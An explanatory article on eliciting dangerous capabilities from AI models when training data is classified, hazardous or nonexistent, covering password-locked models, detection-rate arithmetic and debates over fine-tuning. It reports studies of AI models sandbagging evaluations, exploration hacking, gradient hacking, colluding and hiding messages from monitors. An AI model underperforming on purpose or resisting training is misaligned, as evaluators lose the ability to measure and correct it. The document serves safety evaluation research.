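# Eliciting dangerous AI capabilities when no training data can be assembled

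## Why elicitation by fine-tuning needs data, and when the data cannot be had

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or serious cyberattacks. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text, code and commands. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and governments and outside researchers run them too. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a rulebook for makers of general-purpose AI, lists four risks its signatories must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers.

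These tests measure what a model could do, not the harm it has done or how it usually behaves. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a dangerous capability as potential for harm. Actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and which filters are in place. *FUSE* therefore separately measures a model's knowledge, how firmly it refuses under pressure, and how usable its output is once it complies. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still have the knowledge. How much a capability matters also depends on who would use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, measures danger by how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome, given the actor's existing money, skill and equipment.

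*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, divides an evaluation into four steps. First, the evaluators choose a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden security holes a model might insert into a company's software each month. Second, they build a stand-in for the real situation, such as a set of programming exercises in which the model tries to insert such holes. Third, they get the model to perform the exercises as well as it can. Fourth, they extrapolate from the exercises to the real setting. If the model does less than its best on the exercises, the extrapolation starts from too low a number, and later statistical analysis cannot correct the error.

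### Elicitation, and abilities that stay hidden

Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model perform a task as well as it can. Under-elicitation is measuring less ability than the model has because the procedure was too weak. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several techniques that involve no further training. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line, or generate many answers and keep the best. They can also place the model in a scaffold, a program that feeds the model's output back to it so it works in repeated steps, or have several copies criticise one another.

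Regulators and companies now treat elicitation as part of evaluating a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories of the EU Code must minimize under-elicitation and match the elicitation that potential misusers could manage. Fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a small, chosen set of data, is among the examples. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also commits the company to "fine-tuning the model to improve performance on the capability being evaluated". Because scores depend heavily on the set-up, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that every evaluation report describe its elicitation procedure.

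Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. The first is to stand in for a human adversary. Testers try whatever a criminal group might try, and evaluators judge whether the testers are at least as skilled and numerous as that group. The second is to account for the possibility that the model might perform better in real use than in the test, because something in the real inputs brings out behaviour that the test did not. Redwood Research considers the first fairly easy to assess and the second harder. Missing data affects both, since a tester without good examples of a task is a poor substitute for an expert who has them.

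*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines terms that help explain why simply asking a model may not reveal what it can do. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary would supply the translations. A capability is hidden from a party if a prompt exists that brings it out but that party does not know it. An ability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor but not from the company that trained the model.

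Under these definitions, one successful prompt can establish that a model has an ability, but a model that fails on every prompt tried may still have it, because another prompt might work. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) therefore describes tests that vary only the input as giving a lower bound on capability.

A model may fail to show an ability because the evaluator chose a poor wording or format, or because safety training taught it to decline a request without removing the underlying knowledge. A model that learned from human writing may also answer as a typical person would, and so do worse than it could. Abilities can also be hidden deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "sandbagging" for performance on an evaluation that falls below what a model achieves elsewhere. This is worrying when it is strategic,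 meaning that a model recognizes it is being tested and does badly to look safe. A company might also hide an ability from its auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. To study hidden abilities under controlled conditions, they trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

### How the two kinds of fine-tuning work

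In fine-tuning, the evaluator changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the model performs well by default. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess at the right prompt. The two main ways of fine-tuning need different material.

Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation. The evaluator collects demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task done well. For each one, the model reads the task and assigns a probability to every next token (a word or a piece of a word) of the demonstrated answer. Training then adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. In symbols, it lowers the loss

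L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the task, yₜ is the token at position t of the demonstration, p is the probability that the model assigns to it, and the sum runs over all positions. If an ability is already present and only a habit such as refusing or sandbagging stands in the way, a small number of demonstrations might be enough. Redwood Research's argument is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, and that training should find it easier to remove a habit than to build a skill. But the demonstrations have to be at least as good as what the model could do by itself. When they are worse, the loss rewards the model for being worse.

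Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, and training aims to raise their average score, E[r(x, y)], by making high-scoring attempts more likely. Here y is now an attempt by the model and r is the reward signal, which may come from a program that checks whether a piece of code runs or from a person with a marking scheme. But training can only reinforce what the model tries. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts and the evaluator samples a hundred, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about ten per cent. In the other nine runs out of ten, every attempt gets the same failing score, so training has no better attempts to reinforce.

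A sandbagging model could deliberately make this worse. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines whether a model that recognises what the training is for might avoid high-scoring strategies, so that training never reinforces them. The paper also explains that evaluators still want to use reinforcement learning because anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so prompting alone may miss the worst case. If an ability fails to appear even after serious training, the argument that the model is safe is also stronger.

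With both methods, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The difference matters a good deal if the concern is what the model could do as it stands, but hardly at all if the concern is a criminal who has the weights and could run the same training. An evaluator can guard against teaching the ability by training on material unlike the test, but a model might then sandbag only on the test. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If collusion between models is among the test tasks and the model does badly at it, the developer cannot conclude that the model is unable to collude, because it may have been holding back on that task alone and no training example covered it. The training data therefore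 have to be both good and close to the ability in question.

### Data that exists but is out of reach

The most obvious obstacle to assembling training data is legal. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes a doctrine in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 under which certain information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as it is created, regardless of who creates it or what sources they use. In the 1979 case it discusses, the government won a preliminary injunction against the magazine *The Progressive* over an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and publicly available facts.

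An evaluator without a security clearance cannot safely write demonstrations from textbooks, because a good enough set might itself be restricted data. Scoring a model's answers is difficult for the same reason. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, a model that produced working instructions could well be communicating restricted data, even if it had combined only public sources. The AI company Anthropic accordingly says that nuclear risk is hard for a private firm to assess alone. It relies on a US government agency whose staff test its models and tell the company only what its engineers are allowed to know.

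Companies can also keep data they already have secret for commercial reasons. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers what companies might show outside evaluators about a model's training data, from rough proportions of sensitive material to actual examples from the fine-tuning sets. More detail helps evaluators anticipate what the model may have learned, but it also increases the risk to security and intellectual property. In all these cases, the remedy is for the institutions to agree either to give the model to people who have clearance or to give the data to the evaluator under set conditions.

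### Data that would be dangerous to collect

Other data could be made, but prudent people have decided not to make it. The individual facts may be scattered through the scientific literature, where each does little harm, but gathering them, correcting them and arranging them as step-by-step demonstrations produces a dangerous manual. A model fine-tuned on that manual is a second hazard, and the evaluator must guard it against theft.

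*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides a set of programs for measuring what openly available models can do without their safeguards. The ideal test would pose harmful requests and mark the answers for accuracy and usefulness, but the developers knew of no such benchmark and judged that publishing one could be a serious security risk. Instead, they multiplied the share of openly dangerous questions that a model answers at all by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related but less sensitive knowledge. A model that answered half of the dangerous questions and got 70 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right would score 0.35. This is a workable estimate, though it assumes that models that know more of the related facts can also give better instructions.

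The multiple-choice test is a substitute task, an easier, harmless or public task used in place of the one that cannot be trained on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) uses the chemistry part of the same test, roughly 400 questions, and calls it "a close enough substitute" for illustrating its argument about what companies should publish. It may not be close enough for deciding whether to release a model, because picking the right answer out of four is easier than carrying out a procedure.

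Testing for a dangerous capability may be hazardous even without a dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluating some capabilities might mean prompting a model to take part in weapons development. CSIS notes that safe tests cannot fully reproduce advanced laboratories, military systems or real crises. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also treats methods that draw more dangerous capabilities out of a system as potentially too sensitive to share.

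### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge

When the data for a task is classified or hazardous, someone can still do the task and recognise when someone else has done it. For other tasks, no such person exists. It helps to ask separately whether anyone can demonstrate a task and whether anyone can score attempts at it, because imitation needs demonstrations and reinforcement learning needs scores.

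| | Someone can score an attempt | Nobody can score an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can demonstrate it** | Baking bread: a baker can show how, and anyone can taste the loaf | Speaking a language whose last speaker has died: recordings survive to imitate, but nobody can correct a new sentence |
| **Nobody can demonstrate it** | Opening a safe whose combination is lost: nobody can show how, but the door opens or it does not | Explaining what a prehistoric cave painting meant to its painter: nobody can give the answer or mark one |

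*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting models to disclose what they know, describes a case similar to the lost combination. A vault protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that the owner cannot operate them and leaves the job to an AI. The owner cannot show the AI what to do but can check through a camera that the diamond is still there. Some dangerous abilities may also be hard to demonstrate but easy to check. Redwood Research gives the example of hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. People may be unable to guess which of the many methods suits a given model, but they can easily check whether another copy of the model can recover the message. Human demonstrations could even hurt performance by training the model to use a human method when it has a better one of its own. Reinforcement learning can still be used, provided that the model succeeds by chance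 often enough.

That option is also unavailable when nobody can judge the result. A plan to shift a country's politics over ten years has no known correct answer to compare it with, and the only real test would be to carry it out. Some useful work raises a similar problem. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, singles out AI safety research that people can neither test by experiment nor check by formal methods. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* sums up a common worry about training on such tasks as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that the model learns to reproduce its trainers' mistakes. When people score the attempts, Redwood Research expects the model to learn instead which errors its graders miss.

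An evaluator needs the missing scores to measure the result as well as to train the model. For example, training on recordings of a dead language might well bring out a model's fluency in it, but nobody could then measure how fluent the model was.

None of these limits is perfectly fixed. A person can spend a week examining what a model produced in five minutes, as Redwood Research observes, so people can often judge more than they could at the model's own pace. How much the extra time helps depends on the task, and it probably helps less as models improve. A clearance or a secure room won't help, because the missing demonstrations and scores don't exist anywhere. Evaluators have to find a substitute or do without. Hazardous data is an intermediate case, because a government could in principle assemble it under guard, while everyone else needs a substitute.

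### Capabilities that nobody has thought of

All of this assumes evaluators know what they are looking for. If nobody has imagined an ability, nobody has written test questions for it, let alone answers. The 2025 Singapore Consensus reports that developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use, and cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code. *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of elicitation techniques, notes that people have elicited latent abilities from models long after release.

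More data of the usual kind would not help, because there is no identified task for it to cover. Evaluators can instead explore for unknown abilities. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, outlines a company safety framework that includes both strong elicitation for known risks and open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours. Such testing may find something, but when it finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret because there is no list of possible abilities to measure its coverage against.

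### Methods that could take the place of the data

When a task is known but has no demonstrations or scores, researchers have used two broad kinds of method, one that replaces the missing training material and one that works on the model's internals.

A substitute task is a safer or easier task for which answers are available. For example, an evaluator can train a model on problems that people can solve, hoping it will then do its best on harder ones. Anthropic calls this easy-to-hard generalization. A label-free method uses examples of the real task without outside answers, demonstrations or scores, and relies instead on structure in the model's own responses or internal states. Anthropic calls this kind of training unsupervised elicitation. An evaluator who cannot write down even the questions, because they are classified or too dangerous, cannot use it on the real task.

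The internal methods start from activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true. Most probes learn from labelled examples, though label-free versions exist. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of features and represents the activations as a combination of a few of them, in the hope that people can interpret each feature separately.

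Steering pushes a model's output in a chosen direction by changing its activations as it runs, without changing its weights. It still requires a way to choose the direction, and researchers often do this by comparing the activations from two contrasting sets of prompts. Noise injection adds random numbers to the weights or activations. This should normally make a model worse, so a model that improves may have been suppressing a capability. Both methods require access to the model's weights or activations, which an outside evaluator with only a chat window does not have.

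## Arguments about what elicitation without data can establish

Whether anything can replace missing training data depends on why fine-tuning works when the data is available. Redwood Research sets out the reasoning as a chain of claims. A developer fine-tunes a model on one set of tasks, tests it on another, and wants to conclude from a low score that the model lacks the ability. That conclusion requires three conditions, called here coverage, punishment and removal. Coverage means that a model that underperforms on the test would also underperform on the training tasks. Punishment means that underperforming in training raises the model's loss or lowers its reward. Removal means that training eliminates underperformance that is punished in this way, and that it does not return on the test.

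A developer could avoid the chain by showing that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can work out how to sandbag, whether its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails easy questions while getting harder ones right. These checks don't require demonstrations or rewards for the dangerous task, but someone has to know what score to expect. Redwood Research gives the example of a model manipulating its own activations to fool a probe, where nobody knows how well a model should do. Its essay's judgement that models could barely reason about sandbagging is also out of date. *Exploration Hacking* found frontier models reasoning explicitly about holding back in training when they had enough information about their situation.

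### Where the chain breaks

Different gaps in the data break different links.

| What the evaluator lacks | Link that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Real examples, because they are classified or hazardous | Coverage | The model may hold back on the real task but not on the substitute |
| More than a handful of demonstrations | Removal | Training may need more examples to change the behaviour |
| Demonstrations, though people can score attempts | Removal | If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce |
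| Demonstrations of the strategy that suits the model best | Punishment | Imitation rewards the human method, even if it is worse |
| Anyone who can judge the result | Punishment | The score follows what graders believe |
| Any idea that the ability exists | Coverage | There is neither a training task nor a test |

Whether training on a substitute task helps depends on why the model underperforms. A general reluctance to help with anything harmful would probably also appear on a mildly harmful substitute, where training could remove it. The same goes for a habit of answering like an average person. But if the model sandbags on only one task, as in the collusion example, training on the substitute would have nothing to correct.

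Training on human demonstrations fails to punish underperformance when a model's best strategy is one that no human would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, according to Redwood Research. Training such an agent to copy a human who checks rarely could well make it worse. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives an example closer to dangerous capabilities. A model trained to imitate human hackers fails at a task it could have done by breaking it down in its own way, a better method that the training penalizes as an error.

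Removal can also fail if a model holds back on only one task in a thousand, because this hardly changes its average loss and so gives training little signal to correct it. This matters if a single success would be enough to do damage. The Redwood Research essay on the chain of claims also considers models that keep learning while they work. Such a model might be able to improve at a job over a month because it learned in training to improve over a few days. Known training methods work badly over very long runs, so developers might have no way to make the model show what it can do.

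### The case for trusting fine-tuning

In the essay *When can we trust model evaluations?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues for fine-tuning by asking what an evaluator must assume about a model before trusting each kind of test. Without fine-tuning, the evaluator has to assume that the model isn't gaming the test, because nothing penalises a deliberately wrong answer. With reinforcement learning, the evaluator has to assume that the model doesn't avoid the attempts that would earn a reward. With supervised fine-tuning, when the training examples and test questions are drawn at random from the same pool, the evaluator only has to rule out gradient hacking.

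In gradient hacking, a model arranges its own thinking so that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, fails to change it. The model would have to predict how changes to its weights would affect its behaviour. Hubinger thinks this is so difficult that the test should stay reliable even for models well above human ability, except for unusual designs such as a model that can edit its own weights.

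Later evidence mostly supports this narrow claim. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* draws on research into tamper resistance, which tries to build models that keep their safety properties under further training. Researchers in this field control the training data, the optimiser and the weights, yet further fine-tuning still undoes their work fairly quickly. A model resisting its own training would have fewer means of doing so. The comparison is only suggestive, since tamper-resistance methods may improve and a model might develop its resistance earlier in training. In *Exploration Hacking*, specially trained models resisted reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the abilities they were withholding.

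All of this assumes that good examples are available. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that fine-tuning might expose sandbagging where people can supply the data, as with known software vulnerabilities. For types of vulnerability that no human has found, they object, "We can't train on examples we don't have." Hubinger recognises the problem and suggests starting with weak human demonstrations, then using reinforcement learning to improve the model's performance further. That may work if the model can't distinguish tasks people can demonstrate from tasks they can't, but for some tasks the difference could be easy to infer.

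Even when demonstrations exist, according to Redwood Research, training on them guarantees performance only up to the skill they show or the model's ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. A model that still plays chess worse than a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' games was probably below that level before training too. If it ends up playing as well as a grandmaster, it may have been better before the training, and the test would not reveal this.

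*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an outline for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, has the same limitation. It uses supervised fine-tuning as evidence that the model has no hidden ability, acknowledges that better demonstrations could improve performance, and recommends a conservative danger threshold to allow for this. But a developer would need some idea of how much better the model would perform with better demonstrations to know how conservative the threshold should be.

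Redwood Research disagrees with Hubinger mainly about which causes of failure to worry about. Fine-tuning can fail without any scheming by the model if there are too few examples or the examples show the wrong strategy. Whether elicitation works therefore has to be tested for each kind of task, even if gradient hacking has been ruled out.

### Tasks that people can check but not perform

Carlsmith (2023), in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, asks whether the trust in fine-tuning can extend to tasks that people can't do themselves but whose results they can check. Suppose nobody knows how to break into a computer, but anyone who broke in could make a blue banana appear on its screen. A model knows how to break in but very much does not want to. According to the hypothesis, ordinary training could usually get the model to break in and display the banana.

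Elicitation without data might work because the knowledge is already in the model and the banana provides a clear training signal. But the model could show only failed attempts, and the evaluator doesn't know what a successful one would look like. Carlsmith is unsure which consideration wins. A lot depends on how confident the model can be that people don't know how to do the task. If they do know, they can train it on demonstrations and may change the motives it wanted to protect, so sandbagging is risky. That risk may well deter a model, but in that case the model's uncertainty prevents the sandbagging, and training has not brought the ability out.

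Comments on the essay point out that the hypothesis is true by definition if a model counts as "capable" of a task only when quick fine-tuning gets it to do the task. One commenter suggested that a model is capable if it would start doing the task after fine-tuning on at most 1,000 examples from people who know how to do it. The dataset can be hypothetical, so this definition gives the question a clear meaning even without data, but nobody can run the test when no such people exist.

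### Reporting what is true or what a human would believe

When people can't check the result either, the training signal becomes ambiguous. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their example of a diamond kept in a vault, the AI contains a predictor, which predicts the outcome of a plan and what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake without changing the camera's picture. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must represent somewhere in its activations that the diamond is gone. The owner wants to train a reporter, an added part of the network that reads those activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

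The obvious approach is to train the reporter on simple situations, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. But at least two reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator turns what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the same video and plan. Let s be the predictor's internal state, v what a person can see, T(s) the translator's answer and H(v) the simulator's. In every training case the person is right, so

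T(s) = H(v),

and the two have exactly the same loss. They differ only when appearances mislead people, and nobody can supply labels for those cases. Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. If people get 10 labels wrong out of 1,000, a perfect translator agrees with 990 of them and a perfect simulator with all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for any plausible situation in which a method would fail. They do not predict that training will produce a human simulator, and they also find it plausible that a network would more naturally learn direct translation. They show that success is not guaranteed, but they do not estimate the probability of failure.

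Changes to the training objective might favour the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state without revealing the information in that state.

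The same ambiguity affects a test of a dangerous capability that no human can judge. Suppose evaluators train a model on their own verdicts about small political campaigns, then ask it for the ten-year political plan. The model may have learned to write plans that work or plans that evaluators think would work. Its mark could be too low because the evaluators failed to recognise a good plan, or too high because the model is good at impressing them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, find the same problem in research that people judge badly. They see two ways forward, either understanding how training on easier tasks carries over well enough to predict it, or finding better ways to judge the real task. Removing human labels doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity, because a label-free objective can also fit features unrelated to the truth.

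### What a success and a null result are worth

When people can recognise success, a success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the set-up was weak. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which the 2023 model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the vulnerabilities of one type. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

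Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that part of this asymmetry would remain however hard evaluators tried. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can always hide them, whereas a model that draws coarser ones can't fake those it lacks. Similarly, a judge who can't tell a good forged signature from a perfect one can't establish that a forger is merely good, and only a sharper judge would help. Mahran concludes that evaluators who infer from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume it is cooperating. This result comes from an idealised theory and concerns certainty, so an evaluator who accepts a probability may learn more from a failure if the detection rate is known.

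The detection rate, d, is the chance that a method brings out the ability in a model that has it. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and suppose for now that the method never succeeds on a model without it. After a null result, the probability that the ability is present is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

A prior of 20 per cent means that 20 of every 100 models are expected to have the ability. A method with a 60 per cent detection rate finds it in 12 of them and misses it in 8. It finds nothing in the other 80 models, so 8 of the 88 null results, or about 9 per cent, come from models with the ability. If the detection rate is only 10 per cent, the figure is 18 out of 98, or about 18 per cent, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from a null result. If the rate is 90 per cent, it is 2 out of 82, or about 2 per cent.

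| Detection rate | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18.4% | 47.4% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a more general formula for tests of harmful behaviour. A null result multiplies the prior odds by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the method's success rate if the danger is real and q₀ its success rate if it is not. In elicitation, q₀ is above zero whenever fine-tuning might teach a model the ability being tested. If the method in the example also teaches the ability to a fifth of the models that lacked it, a null result lowers the probability that the model already had the ability from 20 to about 11 per cent, and a success raises it only to about 43 per cent. So if the method could have taught the ability, a success doesn't prove that the model already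 had it.

The required detection rate depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing a dangerous model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. Under Kaur's decision rule, this regulator should approve a release only when the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. With a prior probability of danger of 20 per cent and no false positives, a single null result meets this standard only if the detection rate is at least 96 per cent.

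Repeating the test helps less when the method's detection rate is uncertain. If the rate is known to be 50 per cent, three independent null results reduce a 20 per cent prior to 3 per cent. But if the method is equally likely to detect 90 per cent of cases or 10 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, yet three null results leave the probability above 8 per cent, because they are also evidence that the method is poor. Kaur adds that attempts count as independent only if somebody starts again from scratch, so an expert who writes a hundred prompts, each in response to the last answer, has run one trial.

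### Why the detection rate is so hard to know

To measure a detection rate, evaluators need what Kaur calls a positive control, a model that they know has the ability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. When nobody can demonstrate the ability, evaluators can't build a control by training a model on good examples. If people can still score attempts, a model that has already succeeded could serve as the control. But that model shows the ability readily, so a high detection rate on it is little evidence that the method would detect the same ability in a model that keeps it hidden. When nobody can judge success either, evaluators can't know that any model has the ability, so they have no control.

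Researchers can instead hide an ability they understand and count how often a method recovers it, but this establishes recovery rates only for the abilities they chose. Redwood Research notes that such a test can only check recovery up to a level people have already observed. A model trained to underperform may also differ from one that came to do so by itself, and a sufficiently capable model might sandbag the test as well. Redwood Research thinks success on a varied set of models trained to underperform, together with a good theory of why the method works, would still be fairly strong evidence. Applying the measured rate to an ability that humans cannot judge requires an argument that the two cases are alike.

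An average rate could be misleading even then, because methods may work worst on the most dangerous abilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, let the sensitivity of a set of tests vary with the level of danger. If a model's true level is y, the chance that the tests find nothing above some lower level x is

exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where r(u) is the sensitivity at level u and the integral runs from x to y. If r is 1 throughout, the chance of underestimating the danger by at least one unit is about 37 per cent. If r falls to 0.1 near the top of the scale, the chance there is about 90 per cent. Bova and colleagues expect that exact figures will usually be hard to obtain, but that evaluators may be able to say which levels of danger their tests cover better.

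### The case that the ability only needs pointing to

Missing data may matter less than this suggests. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model able to write complicated code should already have some representation of whether the code does what the user wanted. Its supervisor would then not have to teach the task, but only indicate which of the model's existing representations is relevant. Incomplete or partly wrong labels might be enough for that.

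In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how little information it can take to adapt a pretrained model to a task. They define a task's complexity, given the model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. They looked for short programs that performed strongly on mathematics, translation and following instructions, and some needed only 151 kilobytes. If adapting a model to a dangerous task takes as little information, a rough substitute for the missing training data might supply enough.

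A short program can still be hard to find, just as the lost combination of a safe may be only a few digits long. Vergara-Browne and colleagues usually found their programs using training data from the task, and their measure leaves out the effort of searching for them. The definition also requires a score, which is unavailable for tasks that nobody can judge.

The argument also depends on how much a model has learned in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different stages of pretraining. The ability to do better than a weak supervisor was absent at first and appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining progressed. In their mathematical model, a student with enough pretraining improves on its supervisor at first, then stops at a level that depends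 on the supervisor's bias. Evaluators who share a mistaken idea of what a good attack or a persuasive plan looks like could therefore elicit less than a model's real ability, however much it knows.

Burns and colleagues point out two further reasons for caution. First, future models will probably represent human behaviour very clearly, so human labels could elicit "what a human would say" as easily as the truth. Second, today's models were trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at the tasks in question. No such text exists for an ability that no human has, so what a model has learned about it may be harder to elicit.

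## Tests on models whose abilities were hidden on purpose

Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden abilities, so they build their own as positive controls. They take a model that does a task well, train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password, and then try to recover the good performance without the password. They treat the score with the password as a ceiling and measure how much of the gap between that ceiling and the score without the password each method closes.

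Most later work builds on experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues. Because they had planted the abilities themselves, they could control how much data to supply and what kind. They supplied one demonstration or 512, good or poor demonstrations, demonstrations from a single subject, or only a score, with no demonstrations.

### One demonstration or several hundred

The main experiments covered four tasks: writing short programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The locked models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They imitated a strong model when given the password and a weaker one otherwise, so without the password they still attempted every problem but got far fewer right.

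The demonstrations for programming and mathematics came from GPT-4, not from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. Evaluators are normally in the same position, because they have good answers but don't know how the model itself would approach the task.

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. In the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to each multiple-choice example containing only about one token. The right letter out of four options conveys at most two bits, whereas a worked solution shows every step of a competent answer. A single letter is also easier to memorise, so a model can lower its loss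 without changing how it answers other questions.

For dangerous capabilities, multiple-choice questions are safer to write than complete worked answers, but an evaluator may need hundreds of questions. One worked answer might be enough, but it is the kind of text evaluators least want to create.

The method also uses test problems with known answers, in addition to the one demonstration. The researchers repeated the single example between 256 and 1,024 times and chose the stopping point that gave the best score on the test problems. An evaluator who had the demonstration but couldn't mark the test would have to guess when to stop.

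### Demonstrations that are worse than the model

Imitating demonstrations poorer than its hidden ability should hold a model back. Greenblatt and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the experiment with demonstrations from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, probably because of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a model learns to avoid some of its supervisor's errors. But they stayed below their ceiling, often far below it, however many demonstrations they received. The researchers point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons-related and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their result means that such a test supports weaker conclusions.

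Training on correct demonstrations can also fail to bring out a model's full ability. In the task of explaining faulty code, scores levelled off well below the ceiling when the locked model was trained on correct reference explanations. The strong model had learned through reinforcement learning to write explanations that scored higher than the references, and the locked model came close to its ceiling only when trained on the strong model's explanations. Without the password to unlock the model for comparison, the plateau would have looked like the limit of its ability.

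On two of the four tasks, training on a few of the weak model's own answers also raised the score a little. Those answers could hardly have taught the skill, so the training presumably disturbed the lock. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations, but it suggests that a lock added by fine-tuning is fragile, which makes the successes slightly less impressive.

### Demonstrations from one subject only

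An evaluator who can't assemble data on a dangerous subject may still have data on a related one. To imitate this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task and tested them on the other parts. For example, they trained on algebra and tested on geometry, or trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones. They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then trained it on only one of the two.

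In mathematics, the ability came back in the other parts as fully as if the demonstrations had covered every part. Multiple-choice results varied by subject but were mostly good, even when each subject had its own password. The researchers suggest that correct answers in general stand out more strongly in the model's internal representation than correct answers in, say, biology, so training on correct answers in one subject would bring them out in all. The evidence from separate passwords is weaker because those models hid their abilities less completely to begin with.

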